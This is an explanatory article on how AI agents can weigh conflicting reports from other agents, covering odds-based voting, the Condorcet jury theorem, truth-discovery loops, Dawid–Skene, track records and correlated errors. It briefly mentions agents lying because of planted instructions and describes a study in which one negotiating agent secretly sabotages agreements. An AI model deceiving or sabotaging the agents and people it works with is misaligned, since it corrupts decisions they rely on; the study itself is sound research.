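# How AI agents should weigh conflicting reports from other agents

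## Reports, sources and the basic rule for weighing them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a neural network that produces text, works toward a goal over many steps, reading files, running tools and acting on the results. Agents increasingly work in groups and pass their findings to one another. These findings often disagree, and the receiving agent often cannot check directly which are true. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists studied versions of this problem with jurors, databases and faulty computers long before language models existed, and most of the tools for handling it come from their work. Language models add a further difficulty because many agents are built from the same few models and the same training text. They therefore tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement can be much weaker evidence than it seems.

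A *report* is an agent's statement of an answer or claim to another agent that cannot simply check it. The *source* is whoever or whatever makes the report. An *aggregator* is a formula, program or agent that turns several reports into one answer. A source's *reliability*, written r, is the probability that its report on a given kind of question is correct.

### Who does the weighing

For example, a team of agents might review changes to a company's software. A lead agent receives a proposed change and asks four others whether it opens a security hole. Each reads the code separately and sends back a short answer. One answers yes and three answer no. The lead agent must now approve or block the change, though it has read little of the code.

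Such arrangements are common. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends starting with a lead agent and sub-agents for most uses, and gives code review as an example. The sub-agents return condensed findings so that the lead agent can focus on the main task, but important details can be lost along the way. In other arrangements, agents publish messages to subscribers or write to a shared store that all of them read, so each reader has to weigh the reports itself. The groups can be large. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, cites a figure of up to 300 sub-agents for Kimi K2.6, a system from the Chinese company Moonshot.

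Sometimes the receiving agent weighs the reports itself. *UMAS* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty in groups of agents, reproduces a typical prompt that shows the agent the others' answers, tells it to use them "carefully as additional advice", and asks it to answer again. Another prompt in the paper adds a warning that the other answers might all be wrong and asks the agent to score each one from 1 to 5. In other systems, a coordinating agent weighs the reports. The experiments in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) use a "representative agent" to merge all the responses into a single conclusion. None of these prompts specifies how much each report should count, so the weighting is left to the language model's internal processing.

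The alternative is a fixed voting rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists *majority voting*, in which the most common answer wins, and *weighted voting*, in which agents with better track records or higher confidence count for more. It also lists schemes in which a judge agent decides after the others have argued. Anyone can work out beforehand what a voting rule will do with a given set of reports, and can prove how often it will be right under stated assumptions. The rule also provides a standard for measuring a language model's looser judgement.

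### Why reports conflict

Honest sources make mistakes independently. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) lists errors, missing records, typos and out-of-date data among the usual causes, and gives the example of a web search for the height of Mount Everest that returned 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. An agent can similarly misread a line of code or consult an old manual. When different sources make mistakes on different questions, the mistakes tend to cancel out in a large enough group.

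Conflict is normal even among very good sources. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often a panel of independent advisers will split, with at least two votes on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right on more than 99.999% of questions, yet the panel splits on about 61% of them. A split vote is therefore poor evidence that anything has gone wrong.

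Sources can also be wrong together. Suppose the three reviewers who found no hole all missed it because they run on the same base model, which is bad at spotting this kind of hole. A vote would count that one weakness three times, and the fourth reviewer, who is right, would look like the outlier.

An agent may also send a deliberately false report because its operator wants a certain outcome, or because an attacker planted instructions in something it read. A good record offers little protection against this, since a source can answer many unimportant questions honestly and then lie about an important one.

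In each case, the lead agent receives the same reports, one yes and three noes. Two older fields address different parts of this problem. Truth discovery, a branch of data mining, estimates the true answers and the sources' reliability together, using only the conflicting reports. Byzantine fault tolerance, a branch of distributed computing, aims to get the working machines in a network to agree on a decision even when a limited number of others fail in any way, including by sending different messages to different machines. The basic rule for weighing reports is simpler than either approach, but it covers only independent, honest errors by sources of known reliability.

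### The odds rule

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, exactly one of which is right, and a source with reliability r reports A. If A is true, the chance of that report is r. If B is true, the source has made an error, and the chance of the report is 1 − r. (This takes the source to be equally reliable whichever answer is true.) Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of A divided by the probability of B. The new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the two chances:

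odds of A after the report = odds of A before it × r/(1 − r)

A report of B divides the odds by the same factor. Each further report multiplies or divides the odds again if the sources are independent, meaning that, given the true answer, one source's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. An agent can therefore settle a dispute by multiplying together the values of r/(1 − r) on each side. If A and B were equally probable at the start, the side with the larger product is more likely to be right.

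A source that is right half the time has a factor of 1, so its report changes nothing. The factor is 2.33 for a source that is right 70% of the time, 9 at 90%, and 99 at 99%. A source that is right less than half the time has a factor below 1, so its report is evidence against the answer it gives.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the rule becomes a weighted vote in which each source has weight log(r/(1 − r)). Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, proved that no other way of combining the votes is right more often, given independence, known reliabilities and even starting odds. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, explain why. For any pattern of votes, either everyone on the first side is right and everyone on the second is wrong, or the reverse. The rule always picks the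 more probable of the two, so no other rule can do better. Berend and Kontorovich add that the assumption of even starting odds matters little, because one can estimate from data how often each answer turns out true, and they regard only independence as truly restrictive.

### One agent against three

In the security hole example, suppose the agent that answered yes is right 90% of the time and the three that answered no are each right 70% of the time. The yes report gives odds of 9 to 1 that there is a hole. If the reports are independent, the three no reports together give odds of 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33, or 12.7 to 1, that there isn't. The combined odds are 12.7 to 9 that the change is safe, which is a probability of 12.7/21.7, or 59%.

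Counting cases gives the same result. Over 10,000 such questions, the strong agent should be right and the other three wrong about 243 times (10,000 × 0.9 × 0.3³), and the strong agent should be wrong and the other three right about 343 times (10,000 × 0.1 × 0.7³). The lead agent therefore sees a one-against-three split about 586 times, and the three are right in about 343 of them.

The three weaker agents win only narrowly. The strong agent would prevail if it were right 93% of the time, which would raise its odds to 13.3, or if the others were right 67% of the time, which would lower their combined odds to 8.4. An error of three percentage points in an estimate of reliability is therefore enough to reverse the result. A lack of independence can also reverse it, because three perfect copies of one agent would have combined odds of only 2.33.

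The strong agent outweighs two of the weaker agents by 9 to 5.4, so for this group the odds rule means following the strong agent unless all three others oppose it. Using reliability itself as the weight gives the wrong result here, because two agents at 0.7 would outvote one at 0.9 by 1.4 to 0.9, even though the one is more likely to be right.

| Rule for the group of four | Share of questions right |
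|---|---|
| Majority vote, with a coin toss for ties | 84.7% |
| Always follow the 90% agent | 90.0% |
| Odds rule | 91.0% |

The majority vote does worse than the best member alone because it lets weaker agents overrule the strong one too easily. The odds rule does better than the best member, but by only 100 questions in 10,000, the difference between 343 and 243.

Berend and Sapir (2006), in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, note that a committee of four has only three distinct weighted rules to choose from: follow the best member, take a majority of the best three, or give the best member two votes and the others one each, which is the rule here. They cite a simulation by Nitzan and Paroush in which the members' reliabilities fall at random between 50% and 100%. Following the best member was optimal for 37% of committees, the two-vote rule for 35%, and a majority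 of the best three for 28%. In committees of five, a plain majority of all the members was optimal for only about 2%. These figures show that majority voting is rarely the best rule when members' reliabilities differ widely and are known. They don't measure how badly it performs, since a rule that isn't optimal can still be right most of the time.

The 59% also depends on what the lead agent knew at the start. If one change in ten opens a security hole, the starting odds are 9 to 1 against a hole, which cancels the lone agent's report and lowers the probability of a hole from 41% to 7%. Knowing which answer is more probable also isn't enough to decide what to do, because a 41% chance of a security hole would stop most teams from approving the change, whatever the vote. Sasahara and colleagues similarly would keep a minority answer's warning visible beside a reconciled answer if it points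 to a serious risk.

### Majority voting and the Condorcet jury theorem

When all sources are equally reliable and better than chance, they get the same weight, and the odds rule becomes ordinary majority voting. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives this for language models and applies it to the common practice of asking one model the same question many times and keeping the most frequent answer.

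The Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, describes how accurate such a vote can be. It assumes a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and independent voters who each have the same probability of being right, above one half. A majority of an odd number of such voters (three or more) is then right more often than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. With independent voters at 70%, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time, as often as the single agent at 90%. If each voter's probability is below one half, the majority is right less often than any one voter. A majority of nine voters at 40% is right only 27% of the time.

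Those figures apply before the votes are counted. Once the count is known, the odds rule applies. If the voters are equally reliable, each yes cancels a no, so only the margin matters. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but if they split 8 to 6, the probability that the majority is right falls to 84.5%, the same as if only two advisers had voted and both agreed.

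Assuming that every voter has the same chance of being right on every question can overstate how reliable a majority is. Suppose 14 advisers average 70%, but only because half the questions are easy (89% each) and half are close to a coin toss (51%). The advisers still err independently on any given question. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that their majority is right 76% of the time, not the 94% expected if they were 70% accurate on every question. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann see a fundamental tension between the theorem's two main premises. One can make votes independent by holding fixed everything that influences them all, such as how hard or misleading the question is, but on a misleading question the voters may no longer be better than chance. They conclude that the infallibility of huge groups follows only from unjustified premises, and they defend the more modest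 claim that larger groups are more reliable.

Many questions have more than two possible answers, which strengthens the case for siding with the larger group. Ai and colleagues prove that with K possible answers, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the factor for each report becomes (K − 1) × r/(1 − r). With four options, the factor is 27 for the strong agent and 7 for each of the other three. If those three agree on a different answer from the strong agent's, their combined factor is 343 and they are right with probability 92%, because independent agents seldom choose the same wrong answer by chance. Ai and colleagues shuffle the answer labels to spread each agent's errors evenly, but several agents can still choose the same tempting wrong option, so the proof has to assume separately that they do not.

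In a plain vote among several answers, the right answer can win without a majority if it gets more votes than any other. *Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a lower bound on the chance that this happens, and the bound approaches certainty as agents are added. But the bound is loose. With four options and an expected lead of 20 percentage points for the right answer over the runner-up, it applies only with more than 100 agents.

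Ai and colleagues also tested the weights in a simulation of four independent agents, which answered two-option questions correctly 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The majority vote scored 85.1%, the best agent 90.3% and the odds-weighted vote 91.4%. They then estimated the weights for four real models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, without an answer key. On UltraFeedback, where the task is to pick the better of two responses, the majority vote scored 72.2%, the best single model 73.1% and the weighted vote 73.7%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, the weighted vote beat the majority vote by 90.4% to 89.3% but scored below the best single model, which reached 91.0%.

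That last result is worse than the theory predicts. Together, the simulated agents reached 94.9% on four-option questions, although the strongest of them alone was right only 90% of the time. The real group had members at 91% and 89% but barely gained from the vote. Imprecise weights may explain part of the shortfall, but a more likely cause is that the real models miss many of the same questions.

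## Reliability: estimating how often an agent is right

The odds rule requires a reliability for every source, and for the four code reviewers an error of three percentage points was enough to reverse the result. When some questions have labels, meaning correct answers known from outside the group, we can estimate an agent's reliability by counting how many it gets right. An agent that gets 90 of 100 labelled questions right has an estimated reliability of 90%, with a standard error of three percentage points. But labels are scarce, because people mostly ask agents questions they don't have the answers to. Truth discovery methods are attempts to estimate reliability without labels.

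### What reliability is not

An agent's stated confidence can differ from its reliability. If an agent says it is "95% sure" of every answer but is right on 70% of them, the odds rule should use 0.7. Stated confidence can be used as a probability only if it is calibrated. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) defines calibration as a match between predicted confidence and actual accuracy, so 80% of all answers given with confidence 0.8 should be right. Checking calibration also requires labels.

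Persuasiveness is how readily other agents adopt a source's answer. A long, fluent explanation can increase it without making the answer more likely to be true.

Agreement with the majority can be a misleading measure of how often an agent is right, though it is the most tempting substitute for accuracy because anyone can measure it without labels. In a small example from Li and colleagues, three sources name the birthplaces of six politicians. Source 2 is right about all six and source 3 about only three, but each agrees with the majority on four of the five politicians for whom there is a majority. Source 2 disagrees with the majority when it correctly says Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and the other two say Kenya. Source 3 disagrees when it wrongly says George Washington was born in Maryland and the other two say Virginia.

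The six questions in this table don't contain enough information to justify picking the minority answer, Hawaii, though the survey uses them to show that truth discovery can do so. Swapping sources 2 and 3, and also swapping Washington and Obama, leaves the pattern of who agreed with whom unchanged. A method that uses only this pattern has to treat Hawaii the way it treats Maryland, so it can't be right about both men. There is good reason to pick a minority answer only if other questions, or a few labels, show that its source is better than the sources against it.

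### The truth-discovery loop

Estimating how reliable a source is requires knowing which of its answers are true. Without labels, the main evidence about which answers are true is which sources gave them, so the problem is circular. The usual solution is to guess the reliabilities, use them to judge the answers, use those judgments to correct the reliabilities, and repeat until the estimates stabilize.

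*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) describes a version of this loop for conflicting databases. A is a source's accuracy, which is its reliability. Each question is assumed to have one true answer and n false ones, and a source that errs is equally likely to give any of the false ones. The loop runs as follows.

1. Give every source the same starting accuracy.
2. Compute each source's accuracy score, log(nA/(1 − A)), with logarithms to base 2.
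3. For each answer v, add up the scores of the sources that gave it. The sum is the answer's confidence, C(v). An answer that nobody gave has confidence 0.
4. Turn the confidences into probabilities: P(v) = 2^C(v), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all n + 1 possible answers.
5. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave, and return to step 2.

The accuracy score is the logarithm of the factor (K − 1) × r/(1 − r) from the odds rule for K options, since n = K − 1. It is positive when A is above 1/(n + 1), the accuracy of random guessing. With five false answers, a random guess is right about 17% of the time, so a source that is right only 40% of the time still adds support to the answer it reports.

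Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with sources that report where five database researchers work. Source 1 is right about all five, source 2 about three and source 3 about two.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
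| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington |

A plain vote settles four of the five and leaves Carey as a three-way tie. Suppose the accuracies are 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4, and n is 5. The scores are then log(5 × 0.97/0.03) = 7.3 for source 1, 2.9 for source 2 and 1.7 for source 3. Each employer named for Carey has one backer, so those are also the confidences. UC Irvine gets a probability of 92%, AT&T 4% and BEA 2%, with the rest spread over the three employers that nobody named. (The paper prints other scores, which don't follow from its formula, but arrives at about the same probability for UC Irvine.)

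The accuracies themselves can come from the table. If every source starts at 0.8, the loop goes like this:

| Round | Accuracy of source 1 | Accuracy of source 2 | Accuracy of source 3 | Probability of UC Irvine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 59% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 78% |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 92% |

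In the first round, the Carey question is still a tie. But source 1 gave the winning answer for all four of the other researchers, source 2 for three and source 3 for two, so source 1 is rated the most accurate and its answer for Carey takes the lead. That lead then counts as further evidence that source 1 is accurate.

This feedback is also a weakness. If the loop keeps running, it pushes source 1's estimated accuracy ever closer to 1, where its score becomes infinite and no number of less-than-perfect sources could outvote it. Five questions are too few to justify giving a source that much weight. Dong and colleagues warn against very high and very low accuracies.

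They tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 books, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. A plain vote among the stores gave the right author list for 71% of these 100 books, and the loop gave it for 79%. But the loop's estimates of the stores' accuracy were too high. For the 46 stores with enough checked books to compare, the estimates averaged 0.62, while measured accuracy averaged 0.54. This is partly because the loop in this form assumes the sources are independent, but many bookstores copy from one another, which needs to be handled separately.

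### Dawid–Skene and two kinds of error

A single reliability score can't distinguish an agent that misses security holes from one that reports holes that aren't there. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a model that can, by giving each source a *confusion matrix*, a table with the probability of each possible report for each possible truth. For a yes-or-no question, two numbers determine the whole table. Sensitivity, s, is the probability that the agent reports a hole when there is one, and specificity, t, is the probability that it reports none when there is none.

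Suppose a reviewing agent flags 95% of real holes but also flags half of all safe changes. A flag from this agent multiplies the odds of a hole by only 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, while an all-clear divides them by 0.5/0.05, or 10. A single reliability figure can't express this difference, but the lead agent should act on it by nearly ignoring the reviewer's flags and taking its all-clears seriously.

Dawid and Skene estimated the matrices with *expectation–maximisation*, a general method for fitting a model when some of the data, here the true answers, are missing. Medical researchers use the same model, under the name STAPLE, to merge several doctors' outlines of a tumour, and the paper by He derives the method's loop for that use. For code review, the loop alternates between two steps.

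- In the expectation step, the program computes for each change the probability p that it contains a hole. It starts from the estimated share of changes with holes and multiplies the odds by s/(1 − t) for every yes and by (1 − s)/t for every no.
- In the maximisation step, it treats each p as a fractional count. An agent's new sensitivity is the sum of p over the changes the agent flagged, divided by the sum of p over all changes. Its new specificity is the corresponding fraction for 1 − p and the changes the agent passed. The new share of changes with holes is the average of p.

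Each round raises the probability that the model assigns to the observed reports, or leaves it the same. The loop can still miss the best solution by stopping at one that is only better than its neighbours. In He's experiments with simulated raters, 95% of random starting points led to such an inferior solution.

Rare answers cause a worse failure. If few changes contain security holes, each agent's estimated sensitivity rests on very few cases. If the loop gives those cases too low a probability in one round, the estimated sensitivities fall, which lowers the probabilities again in the next round, and the loop can end up marking every change safe. He measured the effect by scoring how well each result overlapped the true outline, where 1 is perfect. When the target filled 5% of the image, STAPLE scored 0.28 and a plain majority vote scored 0.84. At 0.5%, they scored 0.05 and 0.56. The paper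 recommends majority voting as the default for up to ten raters. These tests used image outlines rather than code reviews, but security holes are about as rare as the targets were, so a team that runs this loop on its reviewers should at least compare the output with a plain majority vote.

Easy questions can also distort the estimates. When all raters agree on most of the data, those cases dominate and make every rater look about equally good, so the elaborate method becomes a vote with an unusual threshold. He advises leaving out the unanimous cases and running the loop from several starting points. Li and colleagues are more cautious about leaving those cases out, because they carry information about reliability and every source looks worse than it is without them.

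### TruthFinder and CRH

Other methods keep the loop but use different formulas. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, compare twelve of them. One of the best known is TruthFinder, from 2008. It gives each answer the score −Σ ln(1 − T), summed over the sources that gave the answer, where T is a source's trustworthiness. If sources err independently, the product of the 1 − T terms is the probability that all of them are wrong, so a high score means they are unlikely to all be wrong. TruthFinder then adds to each answer's score part of the scores of similar answers, so a list of two authors adds some weight to a list of the same two and a third. It converts the result to a number between 0 and 1 and sets each source's trustworthiness to the average for its answers.

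TruthFinder's numbers for rival answers don't have to add up to one, so strong support for one answer doesn't lower the numbers for the others. That may be why it did badly on a small test much like the table of researchers. It rated all four sources equally trustworthy and got one researcher out of four right, although one source had all four right. On a larger dataset about books, the same method reached a precision of about 98%. Waguih and Berti-Équille conclude that no method consistently beats the others.

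CRH, from 2014, handles numbers as well as categories. It suits agents that report, say, how many seconds a job will take, where an answer can be nearly right. It looks for the weights w and the estimated truths that make this total as small as possible:

total = Σ w × (distance between the source's answer and the estimated truth), summed over all sources and questions

A constraint on the weights prevents them from all being set to zero. Under this constraint, with the estimated truths held fixed, a source's best weight is minus the logarithm of its share of the total unweighted distance. Three agents whose answers lie 1, 4 and 5 units away from the estimated truths get weights of 2.3, 0.9 and 0.7. With the weights held fixed and squared distances, the best estimate of each truth is the weighted average of the reports. Alternating the two steps gives the same kind of loop as the others,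 and Li and colleagues point out that a method of one type can often be rewritten as another type.

### Why it takes three sources

The reliability estimates from all of these loops are informative only if no other set of reliabilities would have produced the same reports. Statisticians call this property *identifiability*, and it fails with two sources.

Suppose two agents independently answer many yes-or-no questions, that yes and no are equally often right, and that each agent is equally reliable in both cases. All that the reports reveal about reliability is how often the two agree:

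agreement rate = r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

If two agents agree on 74% of the questions, their reliabilities might be 90% and 80%, about 85% each, or 74% and 100%. Asking more questions would give a more exact agreement rate, but it wouldn't show which pair is correct.

Adding a third agent makes it possible to calculate each agent's reliability from how often the agents agree. An agent's edge over a coin toss is 2r − 1, where r is its reliability. For any pair of agents, the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate equals the product of their edges. Three agents form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown edges. Suppose agents 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Agent 1's edge is the square root of 0.48 × 0.32/0.24, which is 0.8, so its reliability is 90%. The same method gives 80% for agent 2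 and 70% for agent 3.

Reliabilities of 10%, 20% and 30% produce exactly the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%, because the product of two negative edges is positive. The reports can't distinguish three good agents from three that are wrong as often as the good ones are right, so one has to assume that most of the agents are better than chance. A third agent that answers at random doesn't help, because its edge is zero and so is every product that involves it. That leaves only the agreement rate between the first two agents, which isn't enough to determine how reliable each one is.

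The Dawid–Skene model also needs at least three independent agents, unless strong prior knowledge is available. Three agents answering yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers, which give seven independent frequencies. These are enough to estimate the model's seven unknowns, which are two for each agent and one for how often the true answer is yes. Two agents give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

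An agent's reliability can be identifiable and still be estimated imprecisely. For the three agents above, 1,000 unlabelled questions give the first agent's reliability with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, about the same precision as checking its answers to 150 questions against an answer key. With only 100 unlabelled questions, the standard error is about eight points, far too large to settle a case like the one-against-three split among the code reviewers. The formulas also assume that the agents err independently. Agents that share a base model agree partly because they share errors, so the formulas would overestimate their reliability.

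Starting weights matter when good sources are in the minority. Most methods begin with equal weights, so their first estimate of the truth is close to the majority's. Li and colleagues cite a task of extracting facts from text in which 62% of the true answers were each found by only one or two of the 18 systems. An iterative method that starts from the majority answer may end up giving too much weight to the wrong systems. They report that even a small set of labels improves results, so labelling a few dozen questions first is sensible for anyone who plans to rely on such a method.

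### How agents' answers predict one another

Ai and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. From a batch of unlabelled questions, they count how often one agent gives a certain answer when another gives a certain answer. If the agents err independently, these frequencies depend only on the agents' reliabilities, so one can search for the reliabilities that fit best and use them in the odds rule. This extends the three-pair calculation to any number of agents and options. The method produced the weights for the four real models in the weighted vote described earlier. They also tested groups that mixed strong and weak models, and across all 16 groups the method beat majority voting in 98% of cases.

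Their second method, *Inverse Surprising Popularity*, does not use the agents' reliabilities. It adapts an older rule for human crowds, which picks the answer that gets more votes than expected from people's own answers. That rule can find the correct answer even when only a knowledgeable minority holds it. But it works poorly for independent agents that are mostly right. Accurate agents predict each other's answers well, so their agreement is never surprising, and the rule penalizes the answer they agree on. The inverse version estimates how many votes an answer would be expected to get if each of the other agents had answered differently.

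In an example from the paper, two agents are always right and two toss coins. Suppose the first two say A and the others say B, so a majority vote is tied. The inverse score uses the probability that each agent would say A if another agent had given the opposite answer, averaged over the other agents. For the first agent, this probability is 0 if the second had said B, and ½ if either coin-tosser had said A, so the average is ⅓. The second agent also gets ⅓, and the coin-tossers get ½ each. These add up to 1.67 expected votes for A. A has 2, so it wins. Under the original rule, the expected number is 2.33, so B wins.

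Ai and colleagues prove that, given independence, the inverse rule gives the true answer a larger average margin than majority voting does. This is weaker than proving that the rule is right more often. In their simulated group of four, though, the rule also got more two-option questions right. It scored 90.5%, about five points more than majority voting and one point less than the odds rule with known reliabilities. The gains were smaller on real data. For predictions of which women would drop out of a telephone health programme for mothers in India, the inverse rule scored 85.8%, the majority vote 85.2% and the best single model 85.3%.

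### Scoring sources that an agent looks up

Much of what agents pass on comes from documents. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program searches a collection for text relevant to a question and gives it to the language model along with the question. The search ranks documents by relevance, not by whether they are true. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies truth discovery to this setting with a system called RA-RAG.

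In RA-RAG, a language model answers each of a set of test questions once from each source's documents alone, or replies that it doesn't know. Every source starts with a weight of 1. The program takes a weighted vote on each question, then computes w, the share of a source's answers that match the vote, leaving out the "don't know" replies. With N sources, the source's new weight is Nw − 1, and the program repeats both steps with the new weights. With five sources, a source that matches the vote 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.5, one that matches 20% of the time gets zero, and one that matches 10% of the time gets −0.5, so its support counts against an answer.

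This weight replaces the logarithm in the odds rule with a linear function. RA-RAG weights a source that is right 90% of the time 1.75 times as heavily as one that is right 60% of the time, while the odds rule for five options weights it twice as heavily. The linear formula therefore gives the better source somewhat too little weight, but its weights can't become infinite.

Free-text answers need extra steps that multiple-choice answers don't. The program has to treat "There are 24 hours in a day" and "Each day has 24 hours" as the same answer, and a second model checks that each answer follows from the retrieved documents. Hwang and colleagues estimated reliability on 200 questions and tested the result on 1,400, using up to nine artificial sources that contained known amounts of false information. RA-RAG beat both ordinary retrieval and an unweighted vote when the sources differed in quality.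 It still scores sources by their agreement with a vote, so it depends on the same conditions as the other methods.

### Track records

Sometimes the truth comes out later. A test fails, a customer complains, or someone exploits the hole that three reviewers missed. An aggregator that keeps count can then do without the circular estimate. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple formula for online markets. After g good outcomes and b bad ones, the expected probability that the next will be good is

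(g + 1)/(g + b + 2)

A source with no record gets 0.5. One with seven good outcomes and one bad gets 0.8, and one with 700 good and 100 bad gets 0.874, though both have a raw success rate of 0.875. The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes how uncertain the estimate is. For the source with eight outcomes, the standard deviation is 0.12. For weighing reports on a single question, the expected value is the right number to put into the odds rule, and it automatically gives a source with a short record less influence. It would also have lowered the loop's estimate for source 1 in the table of researchers, because five right out of five gives 0.86.

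Jøsang and Ismail also give more weight to feedback from high-value transactions, so that success in trivial ones doesn't dominate the score. Uneven feedback is a further difficulty for agents. If the lead agent blocks a change because one reviewer reported a flaw, nobody may ever learn whether the flaw was real. If the reviewers pass a bad change, the error shows up only when someone happens to notice it. A record built from such feedback measures some kinds of mistake much better than others.

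Language models can supply the counts themselves. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated 20 deals in a row while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. After each game, every agent reported how many good and bad actions it had seen from each of the others, and a program turned the counts into beta scores. The honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments. When the models produced trust scores by their own criteria or from a fixed rubric, the figure ranged from 74% to 98%, and neither method was better for both models. The beta scores ranked the agents well but were poor probabilities. The saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, about what a stranger would get, because the agents recorded far more good behaviour than bad. The scores also measured cooperation rather than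 how often an agent was right.

### When skill varies or changes

Using a single record for an agent assumes that it is equally reliable on every topic. Suppose an agent is right about Python code 95% of the time and about C code 60% of the time, and sees equal amounts of both. Its overall reliability is 77.5%, which gives its reports a factor of 3.4. The right factors are 19 for Python and 1.5 for C, so 3.4 is much too low for Python and too high for C. Li and colleagues describe methods that estimate reliability separately for each topic or group of questions.

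Estimating reliability separately for each topic leaves less evidence for each estimate. If 100 outcomes are spread evenly over ten topics, each topic has only ten. A common compromise is to pull a topic's estimate toward the agent's overall figure when the topic has few cases, but this can go wrong when the overall figure is poor. One version of STAPLE estimates skill separately for each region of an image and relies more on the overall estimate where data are thin. In one test where skill varied across the image, the overall estimate was poor and this version did worse than standard STAPLE.

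Skill also changes over time. Jøsang and Ismail handle this with a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1, which multiplies all the old counts each time a new outcome arrives. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) show the effect in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*. After five good outcomes, the ordinary formula gives an estimate of 0.86, and one bad outcome lowers it to 0.75. With a forgetting factor of 0.5, the same bad outcome lowers the estimate from 0.75 to just under 0.5. The five successes now count for little, which is reasonable if the source has changed but discards useful evidence if it merely had bad luck.

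Forgetting also limits how certain an estimate can be. With a factor of 0.9, the weights of all past outcomes (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) never add up to more than ten, so the estimate is never more certain than one based on about ten outcomes, however long the record is. ElSalamouny and colleagues put the limit at eight. They cite a suggestion to set the factor to 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of outcomes over which behaviour is roughly stable, but note that nobody has said how to find m.

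For an agent built on a language model, the most important change is often a model update, which happens all at once. If an agent with 180 right answers out of 200 drops to 70% reliability after an update, the ordinary formula still puts it at about 86% fifty answers later. A factor of 0.9 would bring the estimate close to 70% within about twenty answers, but it would also discard good evidence while nothing was changing. If the receiving agent knows which version produced each report, it can keep a separate record for each version and start the new record with the old one scaled down to a few outcomes. For example, counting the 180 out of 200 as nine out of ten gives the updated agent an initial reliability of 0.83, which its next few dozen answers can easily change.

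## Independence: when agreement counts as extra evidence

The odds rule gives every report its full factor, and the loops that estimate reliability treat agreement between agents as a sign of accuracy. Both steps are valid only if the agents make their errors independently. If they don't, a second report in favour of an answer adds less evidence than its factor implies, and sometimes none.

### Conditional independence

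The independence that the odds rule assumes, in which one agent's error makes another's no more or less likely once the true answer is fixed, is called *conditional independence*. For two agents with reliabilities r₁ and r₂, it means that

share of questions both get wrong = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂)

If two agents are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 1% of questions. If they are instead both wrong on 5% of questions when checked against an answer key, they have *correlated errors*. When one is wrong, the other is wrong half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

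How often two agents agree doesn't show whether their errors are independent. On yes-or-no questions, two independent agents that are each right 90% of the time agree 82% of the time, because both usually find the right answer. Two agents that are each right 60% of the time would both be wrong on 16% of questions if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on 28%, they share most of their mistakes, yet they still disagree on 24% of questions, compared with 18% for the first pair.

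Variety in what agents write is an equally poor guide to independence. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked teams of small models for rough numerical estimates and raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. The spread of the answers grew more than fourfold, but the error of a ten-agent team changed by about 1% at most.

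Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a model from Google with one from the company Writer on about 14,000 exam questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, though neither company had announced any connection between the models.

### Copying and common causes

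One agent copies another when its answer depends on the other's. Many of the online bookstores described earlier copied their author lists from one another, and a code reviewer does the same if it reads a colleague's finding before writing its own. A common cause is something outside both agents that shapes both answers, such as the same base model, the same training text, an outdated manual or an instruction that is easy to misread in one particular way. A *bloc* is a group of agents linked by copying or by a common cause.

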